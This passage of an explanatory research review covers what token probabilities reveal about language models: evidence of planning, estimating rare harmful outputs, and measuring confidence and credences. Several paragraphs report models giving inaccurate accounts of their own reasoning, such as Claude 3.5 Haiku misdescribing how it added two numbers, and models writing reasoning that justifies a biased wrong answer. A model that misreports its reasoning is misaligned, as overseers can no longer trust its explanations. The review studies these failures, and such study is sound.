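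Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, originally reported replicating the poem result in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. According to a July 2026 correction, the effect occurs at the final token of the prompt, and the line break has no causal role in these models. In one test, the intervention raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 46%. This change happened immediately before the model wrote the rhyming word, so it isn't evidence of planning several words ahead. Jacopin also points out that Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

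There is therefore good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B represent a rhyme at the line break and use it from there, but this evidence does not extend to language models in general. Even in those two models, it concerns the last word of a line of verse, which is quite different from a choice between two actions.

### Correct paths that the model did not take

In a poem, it is hard to say which alternatives a model should have represented. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues avoided this difficulty in *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) by using puzzles with known answers. Each puzzle lists the connections between numbered points in random order, and the model has to write a path from the start to the goal. Every puzzle has two correct paths and a decoy path that shares no points with them. The researchers trained small models specifically on these puzzles and examined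 the puzzles that the models solved.

They wanted to know whether a network's activity before it starts to answer contains information about the correct path that it doesn't go on to write. Comparing the raw activity with the paths would be impractical, because it consists of a very large number of values. They therefore trained one encoder to compress the activity into a single code from a limited set, and another to do the same for paths. Counting how often the codes occur together gives their mutual information:

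$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $a$ is a code for the activity and $b$ is a code for a path. The result is 0 if knowing one code doesn't help predict the other. If each code had two equally likely values and the codes matched 80% of the time, the result would be 0.19 nats.

The ratio in the table below is the mutual information for the unused correct path divided by the mutual information for the decoy. Half of the models learned to predict only the next token, as language models usually do, and half learned to predict several tokens at once.

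| Path length | Training | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 4 points | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 points | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 points | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, so the activity carried more information about the correct path that the model left out than about the decoy. The effect was much weaker for the longer paths. At both lengths, the more accurate model had the higher ratio, although the difference in accuracy was small for the short paths.

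Ustaomeroglu and colleagues call this branch awareness, and it is evidence that networks can represent alternatives they don't choose. But they warn against treating mutual information as a direct measure of planning. It is an average over many puzzles, so it can't show what happened in any one, and a ratio of 7.60 could come from two very small quantities. They also didn't alter the information to test whether it affected the answer. A network that worked backwards from the goal would pick up parts of both correct paths without comparing them. Since both paths were correct, there was also no reason to prefer one over the other.

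### Looking for the branch not chosen

Sion distinguishes content, which is internal information about a possible future; processing, which builds or updates that information; and causal guidance, which is the information's effect on the choice. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others. The path-finding result is evidence of content, and the interventions on "rabbit" add evidence of causal guidance, but neither shows a network going through its options.

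To illustrate what such processing might look like, Sion cites Johnson and Redish (2007), who recorded brain activity linked to location as rats approached a difficult junction in a maze. The location decoded from this activity briefly moved ahead of the animal, sometimes along one route and then along another. Sion uses this finding to motivate studying language models, but warns against expecting the same mechanism in them, partly because a network's successive layers are not moments in time.

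Sion tested whether Gemma-4-31B's internal activity contains information about the option it rejects. The prompt gave the rules of a small maze in which actions A and B lead down separate branches to different rewards, and the model had to answer with one letter. A probe used the model's internal activity just before the answer to pick, from a list of six, a state partway along the branch the model didn't choose. The score was the share of maze pairs in which the probe was right for both mazes, so random guessing would score 1/36, or about 0.028.

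Sion fixed the criteria in advance and ran the test once, on 293 pairs of mazes not used to train the probe. The probe scored 0.020. A baseline that used only simple features of the text and the letter the model chose, and none of its internal activity, scored 0.195. The probe was probably too insensitive for its low score to be evidence that the model ignored the rejected branch, since later checks found that it also couldn't reliably identify states whose labels were printed in the prompt.

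An improved probe scored about 0.69 on the development data. But each maze had only two states at the relevant depth, one on each branch, so a probe that identified the state on the chosen branch could find the other by elimination. A control that did this scored 0.82, so the improved probe could have reached its score without any information specific to the rejected branch.

Sion then redesigned the mazes so that the rejected branch had two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. Paired mazes swapped these continuations but kept the chosen branch and the model's answer the same. The new probe passed its sensitivity checks, identifying a state on the chosen branch from 12 candidates 88.6% of the time and the chosen branch's continuation 75.6% of the time. On the rejected branch, it was right 52.1% of the time, which is not reliably different from the 50% expected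 from guessing.

The result depended on the order of the prompt. When the swapped rules came before the probe's comparison labels, the probe found the right continuation 70.3% of the time. So some information about the rejected branch was available in that condition, though this doesn't show that the model worked through the branch before it answered.

Sion warns that the failures do not show that the model had no representation of the rejected branch. They come from one model, one kind of maze and one kind of probe. The redesigned test was exploratory and could have missed a small effect. Sion estimated that a follow-up with 600 new groups of mazes would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting an advantage as small as the 2 points observed, and chose not to run it.

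Another reason for caution is that the experiment tests for a detailed representation of the losing branch, which is more than weighing requires. A model could compare the rewards at the ends of both branches without keeping track of the states along the losing one. It would then have weighed the options, but a probe for those states would find nothing.

### Feeding a model two tokens at once

A technique called soft thinking feeds a mixture of tokens back into the network instead of a single sampled token. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it as input to the network. The software averages these embeddings, weighting each by its token's probability. At the agent's decision, the next input would be 70% "archive" and 30% "delete". Some researchers hoped a model could use such mixtures to follow several lines of reasoning in parallel.

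Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, found little sign of this in three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. On average over eight sets of maths, science and coding problems, all three did worse with soft thinking than with ordinary sampling. One distilled model scored 72.1% with soft thinking and 78.5% with ordinary sampling.

To find out why, they collected nearly a million steps from one of the models, QwQ-32B, on competition maths problems. They compared its predictions after the mixture with its predictions after the most likely token alone and after the second most likely alone. The predictions after the mixture nearly matched those after the most likely token, and often had almost nothing in common with those after the second most likely.

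This is partly to be expected, because a mixture that is 98% one token should behave much like that token. Wu and colleagues therefore also made mixtures of 60% and 40%, at points where the two tokens led in different directions. They converted the activity at each layer into token predictions to compare the two continuations. The first two or three layers showed signs of both. In the later layers, the continuation of the 60% token dominated and the other faded.

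So even when a network receives two alternatives in nearly equal amounts, it mostly continues with one of them. This counts against picturing the 30% on "delete" as a second plan running alongside the first. However, ordinary generation never puts the rejected token into the input, and a blend of two embeddings is an unusual input for a model trained on single tokens. The experiment also can't settle whether the network weighed its options, because any weighing would have happened before the network produced the distribution that the mixture comes from.

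Wu and colleagues conclude from the first few layers that the model initially considers both paths in parallel. That seems too strong, because the experimenters put both tokens into the input. We would therefore expect traces of both in the early layers whether or not the network later compared them.

### Evidence that the agent considered deleting the files

If the manager wants to know whether the agent considered deleting the project files, researchers who can examine the network could start by looking for a feature that represents deletion and is active just before the agent writes "archive". But if the instructions say "don't delete anything important", the feature might be active only because the word "delete" is in the prompt. As in Sion's mazes, the researchers would need pairs of tasks that differ in what the rejected option would lead to. In one version, the old files have a backup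 and the new ones don't, and in the other it is the reverse. If the activity linked to deleting the old files changes between the versions, it probably reflects the consequences of deletion as well as the word "delete".

Evidence of a comparison is harder to get. The researchers might add a note that the archive is almost full and find that the probability of "delete" rises from 30% to 60%. Because the probabilities add up to 100%, lowering the logit for "archive" by 1.25 is enough to cause this rise, even if the logit for "delete" stays the same. The rise therefore doesn't show that the agent compared the options again and changed its preference, though it can look that way. To show that the network itself compared the options, the researchers would have to find activity that depends on the difference between them, such as a signal that responds both to the nearly full archive and to the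 missing backup.

They would then have to interfere with that activity and check that the agent's behaviour changes as predicted, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit". If the agent passed these tests, it would be fair to say that it "considered deleting the files". None of the experiments above provides this kind of evidence for an agent choosing between actions.

Most managers can't examine the network, but they may have the agent's written reasoning. Suppose the agent wrote, "I could delete these, but the user may need the invoices, so I'll archive them." This is much better evidence of weighing than a 30% probability is. The option and a reason against it are both in the text, and every later token can depend on those words. The agent may have done the weighing in the text, as a person might by writing down pros and cons.

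An explanation that the agent gives afterwards deserves less trust. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, then asked how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Internally, it had estimated the sum, separately found the last digit, and combined the two. They say this mismatch arises because the model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, but learns to add in a different way.

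Reasoning written before the action can mislead too. Maar and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that models biased toward a wrong answer frequently wrote reasoning that justified it. Maar and colleagues infer that the model must have had the answer in some form before it wrote the reasoning. Likewise, the agent might have archived the files regardless of what it wrote about the invoices. The option of deletion could also have played a part even if the log never mentions it, since the poems show that a network can represent a word well before writing it.

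The manager can partly check the reasoning without looking inside the network. Researchers can cut the log off just before "so I'll archive them", replace the remark about the invoices with "the user has no further use for them", and let the agent continue 100 times from each version. If it archives the files 95 times with the original remark and 40 times with the replacement, the stated reason made a difference. If it archives them 95 times in both cases, the invoices were probably not the reason.

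## What token probabilities support and how else to measure confidence

We can read a token probability as a forecast of what the model will write. If "Sydney" has a probability of 30% after a certain text, about 30 of 100 draws from that exact text with the same settings will continue with "Sydney", and the count will usually fall between 21 and 39. This reading holds because the sampler picks tokens at random with these probabilities, so we don't have to assume anything about what the model believes or considered. The forecast is limited to that prompt, those settings and that model version, since changing any of them can change the probability.

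### Forecasting rare outputs

Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that will answer a billion requests. If one reply in a million contains dangerous instructions, users will receive about 1,000 such replies, but a test with 1,000 requests has a 99.9% chance of finding none. Token probabilities help because they show how close each harmless reply in the test came to being harmful.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a request leads to a certain behaviour its elicitation probability. If the behaviour is writing one specific sentence, the product of the sentence's token probabilities gives this figure without any sampling. For broader behaviours, the tester has to sample many replies and count. If request $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$ and the model answers each of $n$ requests once, the chance of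 at least one harmful reply is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

With 100,000 requests at one in 100,000 each, the chance is 63%, although no single request is likely to succeed.

Real requests differ a lot, and much of the risk often comes from the few with the highest elicitation probabilities. A small test probably won't include those, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate. They convert each probability into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores should lie close to a straight line:

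$$\ln\frac{1}{n}=a\psi+b$$

Here one request in $n$ scores above $\psi$. The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test, then use the fitted line to estimate the scores for larger values of $n$. In this invented example, the first two rows come from a test with 1,000 requests, and the other two come from the line.

| Share of requests | Their elicitation probability is above | Source |
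|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

They tested the method on Claude models, using machine-written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the test sizes, 72% of forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high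 because they make a model look safer than it is.

The method assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests, but people who want harmful instructions may try another approach when one fails. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared forecasts of 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 with the rates later seen in real use. It used earlier GPT-5 models to estimate how test results relate to rates in actual traffic. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

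Sometimes the tester wants to know the risk from a single request. If a harmful reply has a probability of one in 10,000, then 500 ordinary samples will miss it 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way around this called importance sampling. The tester alters the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, samples replies from that version, and multiplies each harmful reply's count by

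$$\frac{P(\text{reply from the original model})}{P(\text{reply from the unsafe version})}$$

Suppose 250 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimated probability of a harmful reply from the original is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. The paper reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about this size. The correction works because a string's token probabilities determine exactly how often each version writes it.

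In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study a different kind of rarity. They set the temperature to 0, so that each input always gives the same output, and estimate the share of random inputs on which a particular token ranks first. This share is different from a next-token probability, because a token could rank first on only one input in a million and still have a probability of 90% on that input.

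The experiments used models with one, two and four layers, and tokens that rank first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. The true rates came from running about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and type of input. Each estimation method had only 65,536 runs. Two methods searched for inputs that trigger the token and then applied importance sampling. Another, called quadratic logit decomposition, recorded the network's activity on ordinary inputs, split it into two parts, and recombined the parts as if they were independent. This turns $n$ observations into $n^2$ artificial ones, some of which may trigger the token even if no real input in the sample did.

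The search methods were more accurate, and all three methods did better than ordinary sampling. But a search can fail if triggering inputs are too hard to find. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that the search methods often return an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tends to overestimate. Which error is worse depends on the use. Someone checking for catastrophic failures may prefer an estimate that is too high, but false alarms waste effort. Both papers study single tokens in very small models, which is far from estimating how often an agent would carry out a harmful plan.

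### Three other measures of confidence

A user who wants to know whether to trust the answer "Sydney" needs a forecast of accuracy, and the frequency reading doesn't provide one. Besides token probabilities and agreement between sampled answers, researchers mainly use three measures:

| Measure | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | The question, a proposed answer and a request to judge it | The next-token probability of "True" or "Yes" |
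| Stated confidence | The question and a request for a confidence rating | A number or phrase, which the sampler draws like any other text |
| Probe | The network's internal activity as it processes a question and answer | A score from a small classifier, trained on answers that researchers have marked right or wrong |

The first measure has the advantage of a clear proposition to be confident about, but Keeling and Street argue that it's still unclear how to convert the probabilities into a degree of confidence. Suppose a model responds to "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" with "No" 50% of the time, "Yes" 20%, "Sure" 10%, "Probably" 12%, and something irrelevant 8%. Using only "Yes" gives a confidence of 20%. Adding "Sure", which means the same here, gives 30%. Dividing that 30% by the 80% total for clear yes and no answers gives 38%. All three figures leave out "Probably", which is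 also a meaningful reply, because there is no obvious way to combine its 12% probability with the degree of confidence the word expresses.

A strict format can avoid much of this problem by putting nearly all the probability on two words, but it doesn't make the figure accurate. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training greatly worsened this measure's calibration, and that confidence rose when the chat template marked an answer as the model's own.

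Stated confidence is easy to collect and doesn't require access to token probabilities. But a single statement of "75%" is one random draw, and the same model might have written "90%" on another run. Keeling and Street think the typical value over 100 runs would be more informative than any one report. Repetition can't help if the model always gives the same rating. On one set of exam questions, Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time, so its ratings were useless for choosing which answers to check.

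Probes require access to the network and a set of answers already labeled right or wrong. A successful probe shows that the network's activity contains information about whether an answer is right, but the network may not use that information, as Ma and Rui found with rhymes. Keeling and Street add that the activity might not represent anything like belief. If a model had desires that happened to be stronger for true statements, a probe could use them to predict truth.

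### Confidence as a forecast of the model's next decision

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence is an estimate of correctness. The model first answered a question and then rated its confidence, without being told what would follow. It then saw its answer again and had to choose whether to commit to it or abstain. The prompt explained that committing would show the answer to a user and abstaining would replace it with "I don't know".

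The main test ran GPT-4o, two Gemma models and a Qwen3 model without written reasoning on two sets of multiple-choice questions, giving eight combinations of model and question set. Kumaran also recorded the probability of the chosen answer letter, calibrated with a temperature fitted on separate questions. For each measure, the gap in the table is its AUROC for predicting the decision minus its AUROC for predicting correctness.

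| Measure | AUROC for correctness | Median gap | Range of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, ten labelled levels | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | +0.20 | −0.05 to +0.25 |
| Calibrated token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.02 | −0.06 to +0.14 |

(The median for the 0-to-100 scale leaves out the case in which Gemma 4 nearly always said 100.)

Stated confidence predicted whether the model would stand by an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, and they predicted whether the model would stand by its answer about as well as they predicted correctness.

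A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model commits to exactly the answers it rates at 70% or more, its ratings predict its decisions perfectly, but they can't predict correctness perfectly because some of the answers rated 70% are wrong. To rule out this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate component tied to commitment.

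This evidence is weaker than it looks. If the model does estimate whether it is right, and uses that estimate for both its rating and its decision, errors in the estimate would predict the decision without predicting correctness, just as an overconfident person's hunches predict their bets better than the results. Kumaran accepts that a badly calibrated estimate can still count as confidence. Either way, users should not assume that an answer is probably right because the model rates its confidence at 90% and keeps the answer when challenged.

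The network's activity gave similar results. A probe applied immediately after Gemma 4 answered, before it saw the second prompt, predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Kumaran then changed the activity along a direction associated with stated confidence but not with token probabilities, which changed how often the model abstained. An equivalent change associated only with token probabilities also affected abstention. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) had already reported that, in four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after accounting for token probabilities, although it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

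In four models that reason in writing, stated confidence again predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 cases. Token probabilities lost their advantage in these models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of the seven cases that allowed Kumaran to compare the two. This is consistent with the tendency of answers to get probabilities near 1 after written reasoning.

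### One answer, two confidence scores

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) is the standard citation for preferring stated confidence. It reported that, in models fine-tuned with human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. Later comparisons disagreed with one another, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) found that the disagreement may be partly due to where researchers read the token probability.

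They used the 2023 study's prompt to ask five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They kept each guess and its stated probability fixed, then computed the guess's token score in different contexts. The token score is the geometric mean of the guess's token probabilities, so a two-token guess with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. The table shows averages over 20 combinations of model and question set.

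| Measure | Average score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token score after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token score after the prompt that produced the guess | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |
| Stated confidence | not reported here | 0.702 | 0.433 |

By AUROC, stated confidence did better than token scores after the bare question but worse after the original prompt, though the answers were identical. The measure with the lower ECE also changed with the context in 8 of the 20 combinations. The token scores had almost the same average ECE in both contexts, but they were usually too low after the bare question and always too high after the original prompt. Anyone who sends answers that score below 0.5 to a human reviewer would therefore send far more of them if the scores came from the bare question.

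On average, token scores were better calibrated than stated confidence in both contexts, which is the opposite of the 2023 result. The main results come from small models, though the effect of context also appeared in four larger ones with up to 72 billion parameters. All the models were open and gave short answers in English, so the new study doesn't refute the 2023 finding for the models tested then, but it does make "stated confidence is better calibrated" a poor general rule. Wagner and Abend's theoretical case for stated probabilities is about what training could achieve, so these results don't refute it either.

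Kim and Kang also replaced the model's guess with other answers and had the model write only the probability. On average, the correct reference answer received only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The two answers received the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer received more in 22%. Rewording a correct answer could change the confidence more than replacing it with a wrong one. On one set of trivia questions, the reference form of an answer received 11.4 points more than another accepted form. A model asked to rate "Canberra" and then "Sydney" might therefore give similar numbers even if it nearly always answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital.

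Their checklist for studies that compare the two measures asks researchers to report:

- the prompt and sampling settings that produced the answer
- whether the token score and the correctness label both refer to that same answer
- the full text before the answer when they read its probability, including the chat template
- how they combined the probabilities of several tokens
- the rule for marking answers correct, and the answer format
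- a ranking score such as AUROC as well as ECE, and how they calculated the ECE
- the uncertainty in the difference between the two measures
- the source and exact wording of any answer they supplied to the model

The third item seems to matter most. Changing the context moved the difference in ECE between the measures by 0.287 on average, while changing the method of calculating ECE moved it by 0.027 at most.

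### Could any of these figures be a credence?

A researcher who follows the checklist will know what a confidence score measures and how well it predicts accuracy. Keeling and Street ask whether the score also describes a degree of confidence that the model has.

Their view that researchers mean such attributions literally rests partly on rejecting a simpler reading, in which "the model is 30% confident" is only shorthand for "this token has a probability of 30%". On that reading, the attribution would be true automatically. But researchers attribute confidence in claims about films and cities as well as in claims about which token comes next, and these attributions can be false when read literally.

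On this literal reading, a credence is a mental state that works together with an agent's desires to cause its actions. For a model to have one, a computer must be able to have the same kind of state as a brain. Keeling and Street find that plausible if a state counts as a credence because of the role it plays, not the material it is made of. To show that models have credences, someone would need to argue that credences best explain what models can do. For example, a model that moves through a simulated space by text commands, and can then describe the space, may have degrees of confidence about where things are. Or it may have learned patterns in language that are enough for the task. Keeling and Street consider the evidence inconclusive.

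They worry that present methods might miss a model's credences, partly because of the difficulties with "true" and with stated percentages. They are more hopeful about sampling many answers at suitable settings, but say that nobody has given a mechanism linking each answer's share of the samples to the model's credence in it. Nakkiran and colleagues have since offered a mechanism linking these shares to accuracy, but not to credences.

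This argument is a good reason not to read a credence directly off any single figure. It is a less convincing reason to give up on measurement, because psychologists also infer people's confidence from reports and choices that vary with the wording of a question. A credence should affect what an agent does, and in newer work on abstention, Kumaran found internal activity that is related to confidence and changes a later decision. But this was one kind of decision, and the steering test used one model. The activity that best predicted the decision was also nearly unrelated to whether the answer was right, which would be odd for a credence.

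### Paraphrases, related questions and bets

Three further kinds of test would give better evidence, because each checks for something that credences should do but a single token probability might not.

A credence is about a proposition, so it should stay roughly the same when the wording changes. If a model gives 70% to "Canberra is the capital of Australia", it should also give about 70% to "Australia's capital city is Canberra". Keeling and Street point out that output probabilities vary between questions with the same meaning. Averaging over many wordings would reduce the effect of any one wording, but if the figures range from 30% to 95%, the average isn't a stable attitude that the model holds. Agreement across wordings would be some evidence of a credence, but it wouldn't be conclusive, since the paraphrases might share the words that produce the figure.

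Asking logically related questions tests whether a model's confidence figures are consistent. A model that gives 70% to "Canberra is the capital" should give 30% to "Canberra is not the capital", and no more than 30% to "Sydney is the capital". If it gives 60% to the Sydney claim, we know that at least one figure is too high without looking up the answer. The confidence figures that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues collected for all four options of each question fail a version of this test, since their totals averaged well over 100%. A sensible set of credences must pass the test, but passing is far from sufficient. A table of weather records would also pass, because its shares of rainy and dry days always add up to 100%.

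Bets connect the figure to action. Suppose a bet on Canberra wins 1 point if Canberra is the capital and loses $x$ points if it isn't. For an agent with a credence of 70%, the average gain is

$$0.7-0.3x$$

so it should accept when $x$ is below about 2.33 and refuse when it is higher. By changing $x$, a researcher could find the point at which the model switches and compare it with the model's stated confidence and its share of sampled answers. Kumaran's choice between committing and abstaining resembles such a bet, but without stated stakes.

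Refusing a bet can reflect caution as well as doubt. An assistant trained to avoid mistakes might refuse at $x=1$ even with a credence of 90%. A different choice removes most of this problem. The model chooses between winning a prize if Canberra is the capital and winning the same prize if a ball drawn at random from a bag of 100 is red. If it chooses the bag when there are more than 70 red balls and Canberra when there are fewer, its credence is about 70%. The prize is the same either way, so its value doesn't affect this estimate. The researcher should offer each choice in a separate conversation and shouldn't ask for a percentage first. Otherwise the model could just compare two numbers already in the text.

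Suppose the model switched at about 70 balls for every wording, and at about 30 for the claim that Canberra is not the capital. Suppose also that it looked up the answer more often on questions where its switching point was near 50. It would then be reasonable to say the model has a credence of about 70% that Canberra is the capital, even if the token "Canberra" had a probability of 99%. If the switching points varied with the wording or were unrelated to the model's other choices, the case for a credence would be weak, even if the token probability were perfectly calibrated.

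### Matching the measurement to the claim

The table uses the two running examples, in which "Sydney" and "delete" each have a next-token probability of 30%.

| Claim | Does the 30% support it? | Measurement that would |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 of 100 draws from this exact text will continue with "Sydney" | Yes, if the figure reflects the sampler's settings | None needed, though repeated draws can confirm it |
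| About 30% of full replies will name Sydney as the capital | Only if the reply consists of just the city | Sample full replies and group them by meaning |
| Answers with this score are right 30% of the time | No | Compare scores with outcomes on similar questions, using the same prompt and model |
| The model is 30% confident that Sydney is the capital | No | Check paraphrases, logically related questions and bets for a consistent figure |
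| The agent will delete the project files in about 30% of runs | Only if this token determines the action and every run reaches the same text | Repeat the whole task from the original instructions in a test copy of the folder |
| The agent will almost never delete needed files across 100,000 folders | No | Estimate the probability of deletion for a sample of folders, then extrapolate to the worst ones |
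| The agent is 30% confident that the user wants the files deleted | No, because "delete" doesn't express that proposition | Ask directly what the user wants, then test whether the answer is stable and affects the agent's choices |
| The agent considered deleting the files | No | Find internal activity that tracks the consequences of deletion, alter it, and see whether the choice changes |
| The agent kept the files because the user might need the invoices | No | Change that remark in the written reasoning and compare many continuations |
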